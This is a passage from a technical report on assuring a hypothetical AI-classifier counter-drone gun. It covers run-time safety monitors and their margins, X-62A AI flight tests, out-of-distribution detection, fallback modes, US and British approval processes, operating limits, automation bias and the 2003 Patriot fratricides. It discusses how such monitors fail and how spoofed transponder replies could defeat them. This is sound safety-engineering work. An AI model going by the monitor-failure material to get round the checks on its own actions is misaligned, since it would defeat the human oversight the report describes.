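| Monitor and switch respond | 0.3 s | 30 m |
| Shell flies to the target | 2.0 s | 200 m |
| Total | 2.8 s | 280 m |

The monitor must therefore block the shot if the helicopter is less than 280 meters from the line of fire. That figure assumes perfect position data. If the radar can be wrong by 40 meters and no shell may pass within 30 meters of an aircraft, the minimum distance becomes 350 meters.

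Other details of the gun can increase the margin further. If the monitor checks only before a one-second burst, the last shell leaves a second later, by which time the helicopter has flown another 100 meters. A shell that misses the drone keeps flying, and if it remains dangerous for 4 seconds instead of 2, the basic margin grows from 280 to 480 meters. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

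Engineers can reduce the margin from 280 meters to 180 by using shells that burst harmlessly after one second, but this would cut the gun's range roughly in half. An enemy could also exploit the moving zone, because the gun cannot shoot at a drone that follows a returning helicopter closely enough.

The zone can start anywhere that friendly equipment appears. The US Department of Defense describes a self-defense weapon that opens fire just after another friendly weapon launches, causing the two to collide. A monitor for the gun would need data on launches from the base as well as flights.

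### What the X-62A flights add

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight controls. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how the aircraft limits experiments to part of the F-16's normal range of speeds and maneuvers. *Safety trips* switch off the experimental controller and restore ordinary F-16 controls, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time. The paper analyzes a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly the X-62A in formation with a crewed aircraft. An added monitor would adjust the network's commands to avoid collisions and keep the X-62A inside a permitted area.

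In December 2022, learned agents began flying the real X-62A for Air Combat Evolution, a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA (2023) reported that they flew against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons, without major problems but with some differences from the simulation results. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 21 missions before the program moved on to dogfights. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, and the two came as close as 2,000 feet, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Edwards Air Force Base said the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently and never needed to during the dogfights.

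The program had good reason to keep a pilot ready. Learned agents had earlier won all five of their simulated dogfights against human pilots, but Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

The absence of interventions is encouraging but limited evidence. Even 21 flights without one would only show, with 95% confidence, that pilots would need to intervene on fewer than about 13% of flights. The software also changed over time, with DefenseScoop reporting more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical changes. A flight on which nothing goes wrong also does not test whether the safety trips would have worked.

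*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor more directly, by having a human pilot on the X-62A deliberately try to break the limits. The monitor, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup maneuver, such as a return to level flight. It treats the aircraft as safe if the maneuver would stay within every limit and end in a condition the aircraft can hold indefinitely. As the margin for meeting these requirements shrinks, Guardrails blends the backup maneuver into the pilot's commands, and when no margin is left it can replace them completely. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position.

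If the trials were independent and similar, 14 successes would only support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 19%. Singletary and colleagues' mathematical proof is stronger evidence, as long as the real aircraft behaves like the model in the proof. But those flights did not involve a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a similar monitor with a neural network, but only in simulation, on a model of the X-62A.

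All these limits concern the aircraft's own motion, which its instruments can measure, or its distance from another aircraft whose identity is known. The flights therefore support using a monitor to enforce the gun's no-fire sector much more than using one to tell drones from helicopters.

### Military airworthiness guidance

The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) is an advisory, numbered AA-22-02, for offices that buy or modify its aircraft. It mainly concerns the section on computers and software in MIL-HDBK-516C, the American military handbook of airworthiness criteria. The Air Force warns that neural networks and other complex functions typically do not meet all of that section's expectations for verification. The offices may need "specific architectures" and a tailored set of standards and methods of compliance, and the Air Force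 asks them to consult its specialists early.

Run-time assurance is an obvious candidate for such an architecture, but the advisory does not mention it or specify what a monitor must do. A program could not claim airworthiness just by installing a monitor.

The advisory dates from 26 October 2022. It applies to all versions of the handbook, so a new edition would not by itself make it obsolete. A program should still ask the Air Force's airworthiness office whether a later advisory has replaced it. The advisory does not cover the gun, which is not an aircraft, but it would cover the same classifier on an armed Air Force drone.

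### Checking what the object is

Collins Aerospace's 2020 presentation *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* states that a learned component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture ensures they do not affect safety. This is true only of surprises that the monitor can recognize. If the classifier mislabels an ultralight aircraft as a drone while the barrel points in a permitted direction, the operator has consented and no known aircraft is nearby, every check passes and the gun fires.

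To block that shot, the monitor needs its own evidence of what the object is, and speed is a simple example. If the base expects no drone to fly faster than 60 meters per second, the monitor can block shots at anything faster. That protects a helicopter in fast flight, but not one that is landing or an ultralight at 25 meters per second. The speed check therefore misses cases where the classifier is also weak, and under ASTM's rule the base would have to keep ultralights out of the airspace or stop using the gun while they are there.

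Transponder replies would let the monitor protect slow aircraft too, but not the helicopters that return with their transponders off. The classifier makes its worst mistake on those helicopters, so the monitor would fail in the same cases. The control tower's flight list does not depend on the gun's sensors, but it is incomplete.

Engineers could add a thermal camera with a second neural network. They could not assure this network to level A any more than the first, so it cannot serve as the verified monitor. It might still reduce errors, though by less than its test results suggest. Suppose each network mistakes 1 in 1,000 crewed aircraft for a drone. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1 aircraft in a million. Now suppose that 10% of the first network's errors involve small, distant aircraft, and that the second network gets half of those wrong too. For the remaining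 90%, its error rate is still 1 in 1,000. The chance that both are wrong is then

0.001 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times worse than independence would predict. If engineers had collected both sets of recordings at the same airport, the overlap could be larger still. The US Department of Defense asks designers to minimize failures with a common cause. For the gun, that means comparing where the data for each sensor came from as well as how the sensors work.

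### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Another approach is to check whether an input is too unlike the training data for the classifier to be reliable. An *out-of-distribution detector* estimates the difference, and the monitor blocks the shot if it is too great. The US Department of Defense suggests a similar approach, in which engineers define "confidence boundaries" for a learned model. The system rejects any prediction outside them and may return the decision to a human.

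The classifier's own score is a poor measure for this purpose. It gave the ultralight a drone score of 0.97, so a rule that rejected low scores would have allowed the shot. A separate detector might do better, but it can miss unfamiliar objects and flag familiar ones.

Suppose the classifier gives 30% of ultralights a drone score above 0.95, and in testing the detector flags 90% of unfamiliar objects and 5% of ordinary drones. If the detector's misses are unrelated to the classifier's errors, the gun would treat 3% of ultralights as drones. That is a tenth of the rate without the detector, but 300 times the permitted rate of 1 in 10,000. In an attack by 20 drones, the detector would also block the shot at one drone on average, with a 64% chance of blocking at least one if its errors were independent.

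A more sensitive detector misses fewer unfamiliar objects but wrongly flags more drones. If engineers adjust it to flag 99% of unfamiliar objects and it then flags 30% of drones, the error rate for ultralights falls to 0.3%, which is still 30 times too high, and on average six of the 20 drones go unchallenged. ASTM asks designers to set the trigger threshold so that false alarms stay at an acceptable rate, and to include that rate in the requirements for the whole system. For the gun, there may be no threshold that meets the limits on both kinds of error.

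To bring the ultralight rate within the limit, the detector must miss at most 1 in 3,000 of the ultralights that fool the classifier. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 9,000 such cases without a miss. A program with that many recordings of ultralights would do better to train the classifier on some of them.

A measured detection rate also applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar object in the test. A detector that flags 90% of kites and balloons may flag a far smaller share of ultralights, which look more like the aircraft and drones in the training data. The helicopter with its transponder off is even harder to flag, because helicopters and objects without a transponder reply were both common in training and only the combination was new. The detector adds useful protection, but engineers should not treat it in a safety case as proof that the gun will detect every situation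 they failed to anticipate.

### When holding fire is not safe

Every check so far ends with the gun holding its fire, which leaves the base exposed if the object really is a drone.

Civil projects often have an easier choice. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center design for a cargo drone that operates over unpopulated land. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight before it can reach a populated one, so the operator loses the aircraft but it comes down where there are no people. Stopping the gun is not comparably safe, because its targets are heading toward the people it defends.

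The US Department of Defense wants weapons to enter a preset safe state after a failure that affects safety, and wants engineers to consider the mission and the threats when choosing that state. In one of its examples, an unmanned boat's steering cable snapped and the boat followed its preset response, which was to spin in circles until it ran out of fuel. The Department suggests a remote shut-off switch instead. If the fault is in how a weapon classifies targets, the Department wants the weapon to alert the operator and stop selecting or engaging targets by itself.

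For the gun, the program could consider several fallbacks:

| Fallback (hypothetical) | Danger to aircraft from new shots | Danger to the base |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | None | A drone may get through |
| Hold fire and sound an alarm | None | People can take cover, but equipment stays exposed |
| Let the operator aim and fire using a second camera | Depends on what the operator can see in the time left | Lower, if the operator is fast enough |
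| Hold fire and jam the drone's radio link | None from shells, though jamming may disrupt aircraft radios | Lower, but only for drones that need the link |

ASTM requires a priority order when a system has more than one fallback, and suggests choosing the fallback with the lowest risk. The base has to settle that order before an attack because there are only about six seconds for each decision. The gun could sound the alarm every time the monitor blocks a shot, since doing so has little downside. The choice between holding fire and manual aiming could depend on visibility.

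The fallback also has to be stable. If a helicopter flies along the edge of its 350-meter zone, small errors in the radar data could make the monitor block and release the gun several times a second. ASTM calls this *chattering* and tells designers to prevent it. The monitor could keep the gun blocked until the helicopter is 400 meters away, but that would leave the base undefended for longer.

An enemy may try to trigger the fallback, for instance with the same false transponder replies that could cause the classifier to make an error. The input manager might detect that the position in a reply does not match the radar track. The engineers have to decide whether the gun should then hold fire, which gives the enemy an easy way to keep it from being used, or ignore the reply and risk hitting a helicopter with a faulty transponder.

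A commander under attack may therefore ask for a switch that turns the monitor off. The barrel's mechanical stops would still work, but protection against misidentification would again depend on the classifier and on the operator checking the camera picture. The engineers would have to justify using the gun with the monitor off as if it had never had one, because no evidence about the monitor would apply to that setting.

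## Approving the weapon for use and setting its operating limits

At the end of development, the hypothetical gun has test results, a run-time monitor and some known weaknesses. Its 2,000 test recordings of crewed aircraft support a claimed error rate of about 1 in 670, but the requirement is 1 in 10,000. (All figures for the gun are invented.) Somebody has to decide whether a base may use the gun anyway and under what restrictions, and then be accountable for the remaining risk.

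### Four approvals with different questions

When Americans call a weapon "approved", they may mean any of four things:

| Approval | Question | Who examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon safety review | Have engineers found and controlled the ways the gun could cause a mishap? | A safety board of the military service that is buying it |
| Operational test | Can ordinary soldiers do their job with the gun in realistic conditions? | Independent military testers, with Pentagon oversight of major programs |
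| Legal review | Is the gun lawful, particularly under the law of war? | Government lawyers |
| Policy review of autonomy | Does the gun leave people enough judgment over the use of force? | Three senior Pentagon officials, unless the gun is exempt |

The Navy's safety board is the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, and the Air Force's is the Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.69 requires a joint process for weapon safety reviews, and a companion manual gives the steps and criteria.

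Success in one review may be poor evidence for another. In an operational test, soldiers might shoot down 57 of 60 drones and hold fire during all 30 helicopter flights. That would be an excellent result against drones, but 30 flights are only enough to show that the gun fires on fewer than about 10% of helicopters. Lawyers could find the gun lawful for use against drones without estimating how often it fires on helicopters.

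Separate reviews can all miss the same fault. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a cyber team that looks for ordinary software flaws and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical reliability. Neither examines whether an enemy could make the robot move dangerously by feeding its model a manipulated input. The gun's reviewers could miss false transponder replies in the same way if the cyber team treats them as a sensor problem and the safety board assumes they are genuine. Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, propose a single argument that draws on the evidence from all the reviews. It would resemble a British safety case with legal and security claims added.

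### Who accepts the remaining risk

The safety boards examine the evidence and make recommendations, but they do not accept the risk. Under American acquisition rules, the level of risk determines who can accept it. The service's acquisition executive accepts High risks, a program executive officer (who oversees a group of programs) accepts Serious ones, and the program manager accepts the rest. A representative of the future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

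The gun's main hazard is catastrophic in severity and remote in probability, so the risk is Serious, or High if the program chooses the veto arrangement without finishing the code analysis. Rating the probability "improbable" instead of "remote" would lower the risk to Medium, which the manager could accept personally. In the example figures in MIL-STD-882E, "improbable" means less than one chance in a million over an item's life. The gun's test results fall far short of supporting that rating, so a reviewer should ask what other evidence supports it.

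All three officials who can accept the risk work in acquisition. The users' representative speaks for future units in general and may never have visited this base. The base commander therefore inherits a risk that other people accepted, and he will know the conditions they attached only if someone tells him.

### Human judgment and the exemption for base defense

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". Neither did the previous version, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*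 pointed out.

The Department calls a weapon *autonomous* if, once someone activates it, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The gun is semi-autonomous while the operator decides on each target and pulls the trigger. The veto arrangement makes it autonomous, because it will fire if the operator does nothing.

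Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. At the first review, the officials check that the design permits human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. At the second, they check that tests have demonstrated the human controls and that the program can detect changes in environment, data and use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

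The gun would probably not need senior review, even with the veto arrangement. The Department exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they select and engage only *materiel*, which means equipment, including drones, and not people.

Whether the gun qualifies as *operator-supervised* depends partly on the six-second veto window, because operators of such a weapon must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. If six seconds is too short to recognize a helicopter, operators cannot do this with the veto button, and the gun arguably needs senior review. The classifier's software control category (1 or 2) also depended on whether six seconds is long enough, so the program should answer that question once, in trials with real operators, and use the answer for both decisions.

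The exemption also depends on what the gun is intended to hit. Nobody intends it to hit helicopters, so the risk that it will, which is its worst hazard, doesn't affect whether senior officials review it. The exemption has the same weakness for any weapon whose main danger is misidentifying its target.

Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review, system safety work and trained operators. The Department also wants programs to document why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding. If the commander later wanted to use the gun against people climbing the fence, he would need senior approval.

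Outsiders have little evidence of how well the senior review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. The Pentagon later declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

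### Testing before and after approval

The Department of Defense requires verification, validation and realistic testing against enemies who adapt, whether or not a weapon is exempt. It explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. It does not specify an acceptable rate, and leaves its research office to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

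After the initial operational test, programs must keep collecting data and test any changes to make sure safety features still work. Testers look for new operating states and study how the weapon behaves in each one. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

Looking for new states to test suits an interlock better than a classifier. Retraining a classifier may leave the gun with the same states (loaded, connected, tracking a "drone") but change which objects it labels as drones. A tester who looked only for new states would then find nothing to test. The program should therefore rely on the broader duty to test any change, which covers retraining.

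The Department also wants proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behavior, but each retraining restarts the count of successful trials. Engineers might produce a corrected classifier in two days and then need two years of new recordings to test it. They could reuse old recordings that played no part in the correction, but would have to tell the approving official how much of the old evidence they were relying on.

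A change in surroundings can also require more testing, even if the weapon stays the same, and each service must monitor for such changes. Some AI projects seem unprepared to do this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The ten projects included tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage.

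### The revision ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. As of the start of December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision of the 2023 text.

The Pentagon may have an unpublished new version. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing the change publicly, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A program should ask the Pentagon's policy office which version applies before relying on the 2023 exemptions.

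The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might contain. The White House wants military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this would require the gun's engineers to provide evidence of how it performs in fog, although they have told the base not to use it in fog. It would be more useful to require that the gun stop safely when fog arrives.

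Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a rapid update would weaken the safeguards. In a letter to the defense secretary, he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions, while CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike. For a program like the gun's, a small change in the definition could matter more than a new testing rule, because it could determine whether senior officials review the weapon at all.

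### The British route

Britain also separates its AI policy from its safety rules. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, whose first part dates from November 2024, covers AI throughout defense, including weapons. Each major defense organization must name a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and projects must manage ethical as well as technical risks. JSP 936 adds to the existing safety rules, so a project that follows it must still make the ordinary safety case.

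Two Defence Standards apply to the contractor when the ministry includes them in the contract. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for the whole system, including the record of hazards and the evidence for the safety case. Defence Standard 00-055 covers how failures in software and programmable electronics, which it calls "programmable elements", could contribute to those hazards. Both leave more of the method open than the task lists in MIL-STD-882E. A contractor could propose the York method, AMLAS, for the gun's classifier, but would have to persuade the ministry that it was adequate. This flexibility helps with new technology, but the ministry needs enough expertise to reject a bad argument.

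British lawyers review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol and bases its legal reviews on Pentagon policy.

American and British practice differ most in who owns the risk. An American official accepts a risk at a particular level, and commanders must then use the weapon in line with its testing and approval. In Britain, the people responsible must show that a risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the expense and effort of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. For military aircraft in service, RA 1205 places that duty on the operating duty holder, and British defense uses duty holders for other dangerous activities too.

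If the British army bought the gun and appointed a duty holder for it, that person would have the authority to stop its use and a good chance of knowing that returning helicopters keep their transponders off. The American program executive officer is further from the unit and probably less likely to know this. But an owner in the chain of command helps only if he receives the safety case in a form he can question, which did not happen with the Nimrod.

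### Turning test results into limits

Whoever accepts the risk can make it smaller by restricting use. Suppose 40 crewed aircraft pass the gun each day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and the classifier is as bad as its tests allow:

| Error rate | Time in engagement mode | Crewed aircraft labeled "drone" with a score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the requirement) | All year | About 1.5 a year |
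| 1 in 670 (what the tests support) | All year | About 22 a year |
| 1 in 670 | 20 hours a year | About 1 every 20 years |

The operator or the monitor may still stop the shot in each case. Fewer aircraft are in danger if the gun has the weaker evidence but is limited to 20 hours in engagement mode than if the classifier met its requirement and the gun stayed in that mode all year. An approving official might reasonably accept the gun on those terms, for use only after a warning of attack.

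The calculation depends on the 1 in 670 bound. If the recordings of each flight succeed or fail together, the bound rises to about 3%, and the figure in the last row becomes one aircraft a year. The tests also include no helicopters with their transponders off, which may be more common during an attack.

The official would then attach limits such as these:

| Limit (hypothetical) | Evidence behind it | How the crew would know they had passed it |
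|---|---|---|
| Light: no firing when the sun is below 15 degrees and within 30 degrees of the camera's line of sight | The classifier mislabels 5% of objects in low sun and 0.1% in normal light | The computer works out the sun's position from the time and camera angle, and warns them |
| Weather: a visibility reading of at least 3.75 km | Tests cover visibility down to 3 km, and the sensor may read 25% too high | The sensor reading appears on the console |
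| Range: 2 km in daylight, 1 km at dusk | Error rates for each combination of distance and light | The radar gives the range, and the computer blocks longer shots |
| Sector: at least 4 degrees from the helicopter landing area | Tests of how fast the barrel turns and the monitor responds | The monitor blocks the shot and the console shows why |
| Targets: drone types in the test data, with no ultralights in the airspace | Error rates for each type of object | They often would not know |
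| Firing mode: the operator pulls the trigger for each burst | The program finished the software tasks for the advisory arrangement only | The console shows the mode, and a lock prevents automatic firing |
| Software: one named version of the classifier and its image processing | The test reports identify those exact files | The computer checks the files at start-up and will not arm the gun if they differ |
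| Expiry: 12 months or 20 hours in engagement mode, or earlier if a new aircraft type arrives or someone replaces a sensor | Recordings of current traffic with the current sensors | A clock and a counter show the first two; the crew needs to hear about the others |

Each limit needs to use the same measurement as the tests. If the testers sorted recordings into "normal light" and "low sun" by eye, nobody can tell whether 15 degrees is the right boundary. They need to log the time and camera direction of every recording so that they can calculate where the sun was and find the angle at which errors start to increase. The limit is hard to set later if these details weren't logged during testing.

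The visibility limit needs a margin for the sensor's error. A reading of 3.75 kilometers could mean a true visibility of only 3 kilometers, the lowest the evidence covers. The official should also ask how often the reading is updated, since a report that is half an hour old may miss incoming fog.

Limits that work separately can also fail in combination, which is why the range limit varies with the light. For example, the light limit might permit firing at dusk and the weather limit might permit firing with 4 kilometers of visibility, even though the testers made no recordings at dusk with that visibility. If there are too many combinations for a crew to remember, the fire-control computer should store the full table and show only whether the gun may fire now.

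The software limit also protects the base from a supplier's well-meant updates. The White House memorandum calls for contracts that bar companies from materially modifying a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The gun's file check would enforce this restriction, as long as the supplier cannot change the list of permitted files.

The 12-month limit has the least scientific basis of the limits. A frozen model does not wear out, and no test shows that it becomes unsafe after a year. But because the approval expires, someone has to check whether the traffic, the sensors and the enemy's drones still resemble those in the tests. Kapusta and colleagues argue that any declaration of assurance for an AI system should depend on continuing work to maintain it. An expiry date helps enforce that principle, because the gun becomes unavailable if nobody does the work. The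 Pentagon's September 2026 counter-drone memorandum also encourages time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports.

The unit needs the whole table, including the evidence column. A commander who reads only "visibility at least 3.75 kilometers" may take it for routine caution and ignore it after a night of attacks. If he also reads that nobody has tested the classifier in thicker fog, he can see the risk he would be taking. The release should also name the official who accepted the risk and tell the commander how to reach that official's staff at night, when he is most likely to want an exception.

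### Limits that nobody at the gun can observe

The target limit is circular. It bars the crew from using the gun while ultralights are in the airspace, but at a distance the classifier may be their only way to tell an ultralight from a drone. If the classifier mistakes an ultralight for a drone, the console shows a drone and the crew believes it is still operating within the limit.

A limit based on transponders has a similar problem. The official could allow the weapon to be used only when every crewed aircraft nearby has its transponder on. But drones send no replies, so when an object doesn't reply, the crew cannot tell whether it is a drone or a crewed aircraft that puts them outside the limit.

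In both cases, someone other than the gun crew can keep the limit. The control tower can close the airspace to ultralights, though it cannot be sure that every pilot will obey. The helicopter squadron can order its crews to turn on their transponders within 5 kilometers of the base, if the danger from the gun is greater than the danger of revealing their position. The approval then has to bind the tower and the squadron as well as the gun crew, so someone who commands all three has to sign it.

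It is not obvious who could monitor other conditions. Nobody at the base can look at the sky and judge whether it resembles the training data, or whether today's drones differ from last month's in a way that matters to the classifier. Haze building up on the camera lens is easier to detect, because the crew can point the camera at a marked board each morning and compare the picture with a stored one. This check would not detect an unfamiliar drone.

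An approving official should not count a limit as reducing risk if neither a person nor a machine can check whether it is being met. If the gun is acceptably safe only when the drones resemble those in the tests, and nobody can tell when they no longer do, the official has to judge the risk as though the drones already differ from those tested.

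## Operating the weapon within its limits

The crew of the hypothetical gun receives a released weapon and a table of limits, and has about six seconds for each decision. (All figures for the gun are invented.) A crew can follow most of the twelve operational precepts in the US Department of Defense's 2021 guide only if engineers have built matching features. The precepts often refer to a *control entity*, the person or software with authority to direct the weapon at that moment.

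### One night at the gun

The Department wants crews to treat an unmanned system as unsafe until they have verified otherwise, especially if it has been out of sight or out of contact. Before starting a task, they should also confirm that the system is in the state they intended. An operator coming on watch therefore runs the self-test and checks the sensors and the firing circuit, using a console that must report the gun's actual state as well as the last command. A lamp that lights when the computer orders the circuit to disconnect confirms only the order, so the circuit needs a sensor to detect whether it really disconnected. Neither the lamp nor the sensor can show whether the classifier will recognize the aircraft it encounters during that watch.

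The crew should load and energize the gun as late as possible, to limit how long people nearby are in danger. They need a switch that isolates the firing circuit and reconnects it quickly. If reconnecting took 20 seconds, a crew that expected drones would probably leave the circuit connected all night. The Department gives the example of a defensive system that could fire at a false radar image because nobody had isolated its power.

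Operators should know at every stage when autonomous behavior is active. The Department suggests clear labels and firing controls separate from those for searching and identifying. This matters a great deal for the gun, because the console picture could look the same in the advisory and veto arrangements, yet in the veto arrangement the gun fires if the operator does nothing. The operator needs a prominent mode indicator, and preferably a veto button that feels nothing like the trigger.

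Next, an object approaches and the classifier labels it a drone. Under the precepts, a weapon should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a control entity under criteria that the operator set or verified beforehand. The Department prefers human consent. In the advisory arrangement, the operator needs a trigger whose signal the computer cannot produce by itself. In the veto arrangement, software provides the consent, and one of its criteria is a drone score above 0.95. The operator could satisfy the precept by checking that setting, but he would still have no way to verify that the weapon won't fire on ultralights because they also score above 0.95.

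If the classifier starts labeling birds as drones, the operator should be able to take control "as appropriate and feasible". He needs a way to aim the gun by hand, a picture that does not depend on the classifier, and enough time to use them, since an override is of little use with two seconds left. The Department mentions time in another example, in which civilians wander into a convoy of robotic vehicles and the operator must have enough time to regain control.

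The operator should also be able to abort. The Department wants the abort function kept separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command path, so that one fault cannot disable both. On a gun, the abort button should cut power to the firing circuit directly, because a button that sent a request to the fire-control computer would fail if the computer froze. Either kind of button can prevent the next shell from being fired, but neither can stop a shell already in flight.

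At midnight a second soldier takes over from another console. The first soldier keeps control until the second confirms that he has received the information he needs, and only then tells him to take over. The gun must accept commands from one console at a time and show both soldiers which console is in control. The information handed over should include intermittent faults, because a console that lists only current faults won't show that the camera dropped out twice at ten o'clock if it has worked since.

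Crews also need training and approved procedures, but the Department advises programs to reduce the need for training through engineering where they can. The precept that operators should be able to switch off learning does not apply to this gun, because its frozen model does not learn in service.

### How much the operator's check is worth

Suppose the classifier labels 0.1% of crewed aircraft as drones, and the operator fails to notice 10% of those errors. The share of aircraft that both get wrong is

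0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

If the operator instead relies on the same display that shows the classifier's label and misses 80% of the errors, the share is 0.08%. With 40 crewed aircraft a day and the gun in engagement mode all year, the gun would fire on about 12 aircraft a year instead of about 1.5, unless the run-time monitor blocks the shot.

The 10% must be the operator's miss rate on aircraft that the classifier has already mislabeled. The operator and the classifier may both fail on the same small, distant ultralight, as two neural networks might, so a program that used the operator's miss rate on ordinary traffic would overestimate the safeguard.

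Trainers could measure how often operators miss false "drone" labels by planting them in realistic exercises. If operators caught all of 29 independent planted errors, the program could claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10% of such errors. The exercises also need real drones, since an operator who refused every shot would otherwise get a perfect score.

Such exercises may still overstate how well operators perform, because the operators know they are being tested. On the figures above, a real error would occur about once every 25 days. A soldier who stood a quarter of the watches would encounter one about every 100 days, after a long run of correct labels had led him to trust the classifier.

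Laboratory studies suggest that a high miss rate is plausible. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

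In an earlier experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers steer, manage fuel and supervise an automatic engine monitor at the same time. The volunteers caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. People who only had to supervise the monitor did much better. The gun's operator is likely to be in the worst of these positions, with a fairly consistent classifier and other duties at the console.

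The experiments used volunteers in a laboratory with nobody's life at stake, so a safety case should not rely on their percentages. Trained soldiers might do better, or fatigue and fear might make them do worse. But the experiments are good reason to reject a safety case that assumes a low miss rate without measurements to support it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated Patriot's performance and published a short summary of its classified report. It judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage.

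Patriot's assigned role was to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It had no assigned role against aircraft. One of the two friendly aircraft it shot down was classified as an anti-radiation missile, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

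One was the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft (*identification friend or foe*, or IFF), which "performed very poorly". Training exercises had exposed the problem many times, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Another was that air-defense systems did not share and match their radar tracks well, so a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak connection to its own battalion headquarters.

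The remaining shortfall was in how people and software worked together. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but this war had 9 missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose the software recognized every real missile and mistook 1 in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile (an invented rate). It would produce about four false missile labels and nine true ones, so nearly a third of the labels would be wrong. If the enemy had fired 1,000 missiles, less than 1% of the labels would have been wrong.

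Operators also had little independent evidence. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displayed the computers' conclusions as icons. A crew looking at a missile icon could not see that the object was a Tornado. The IFF reply should have supplied a separate check, but IFF was the part of the system that worked worst.

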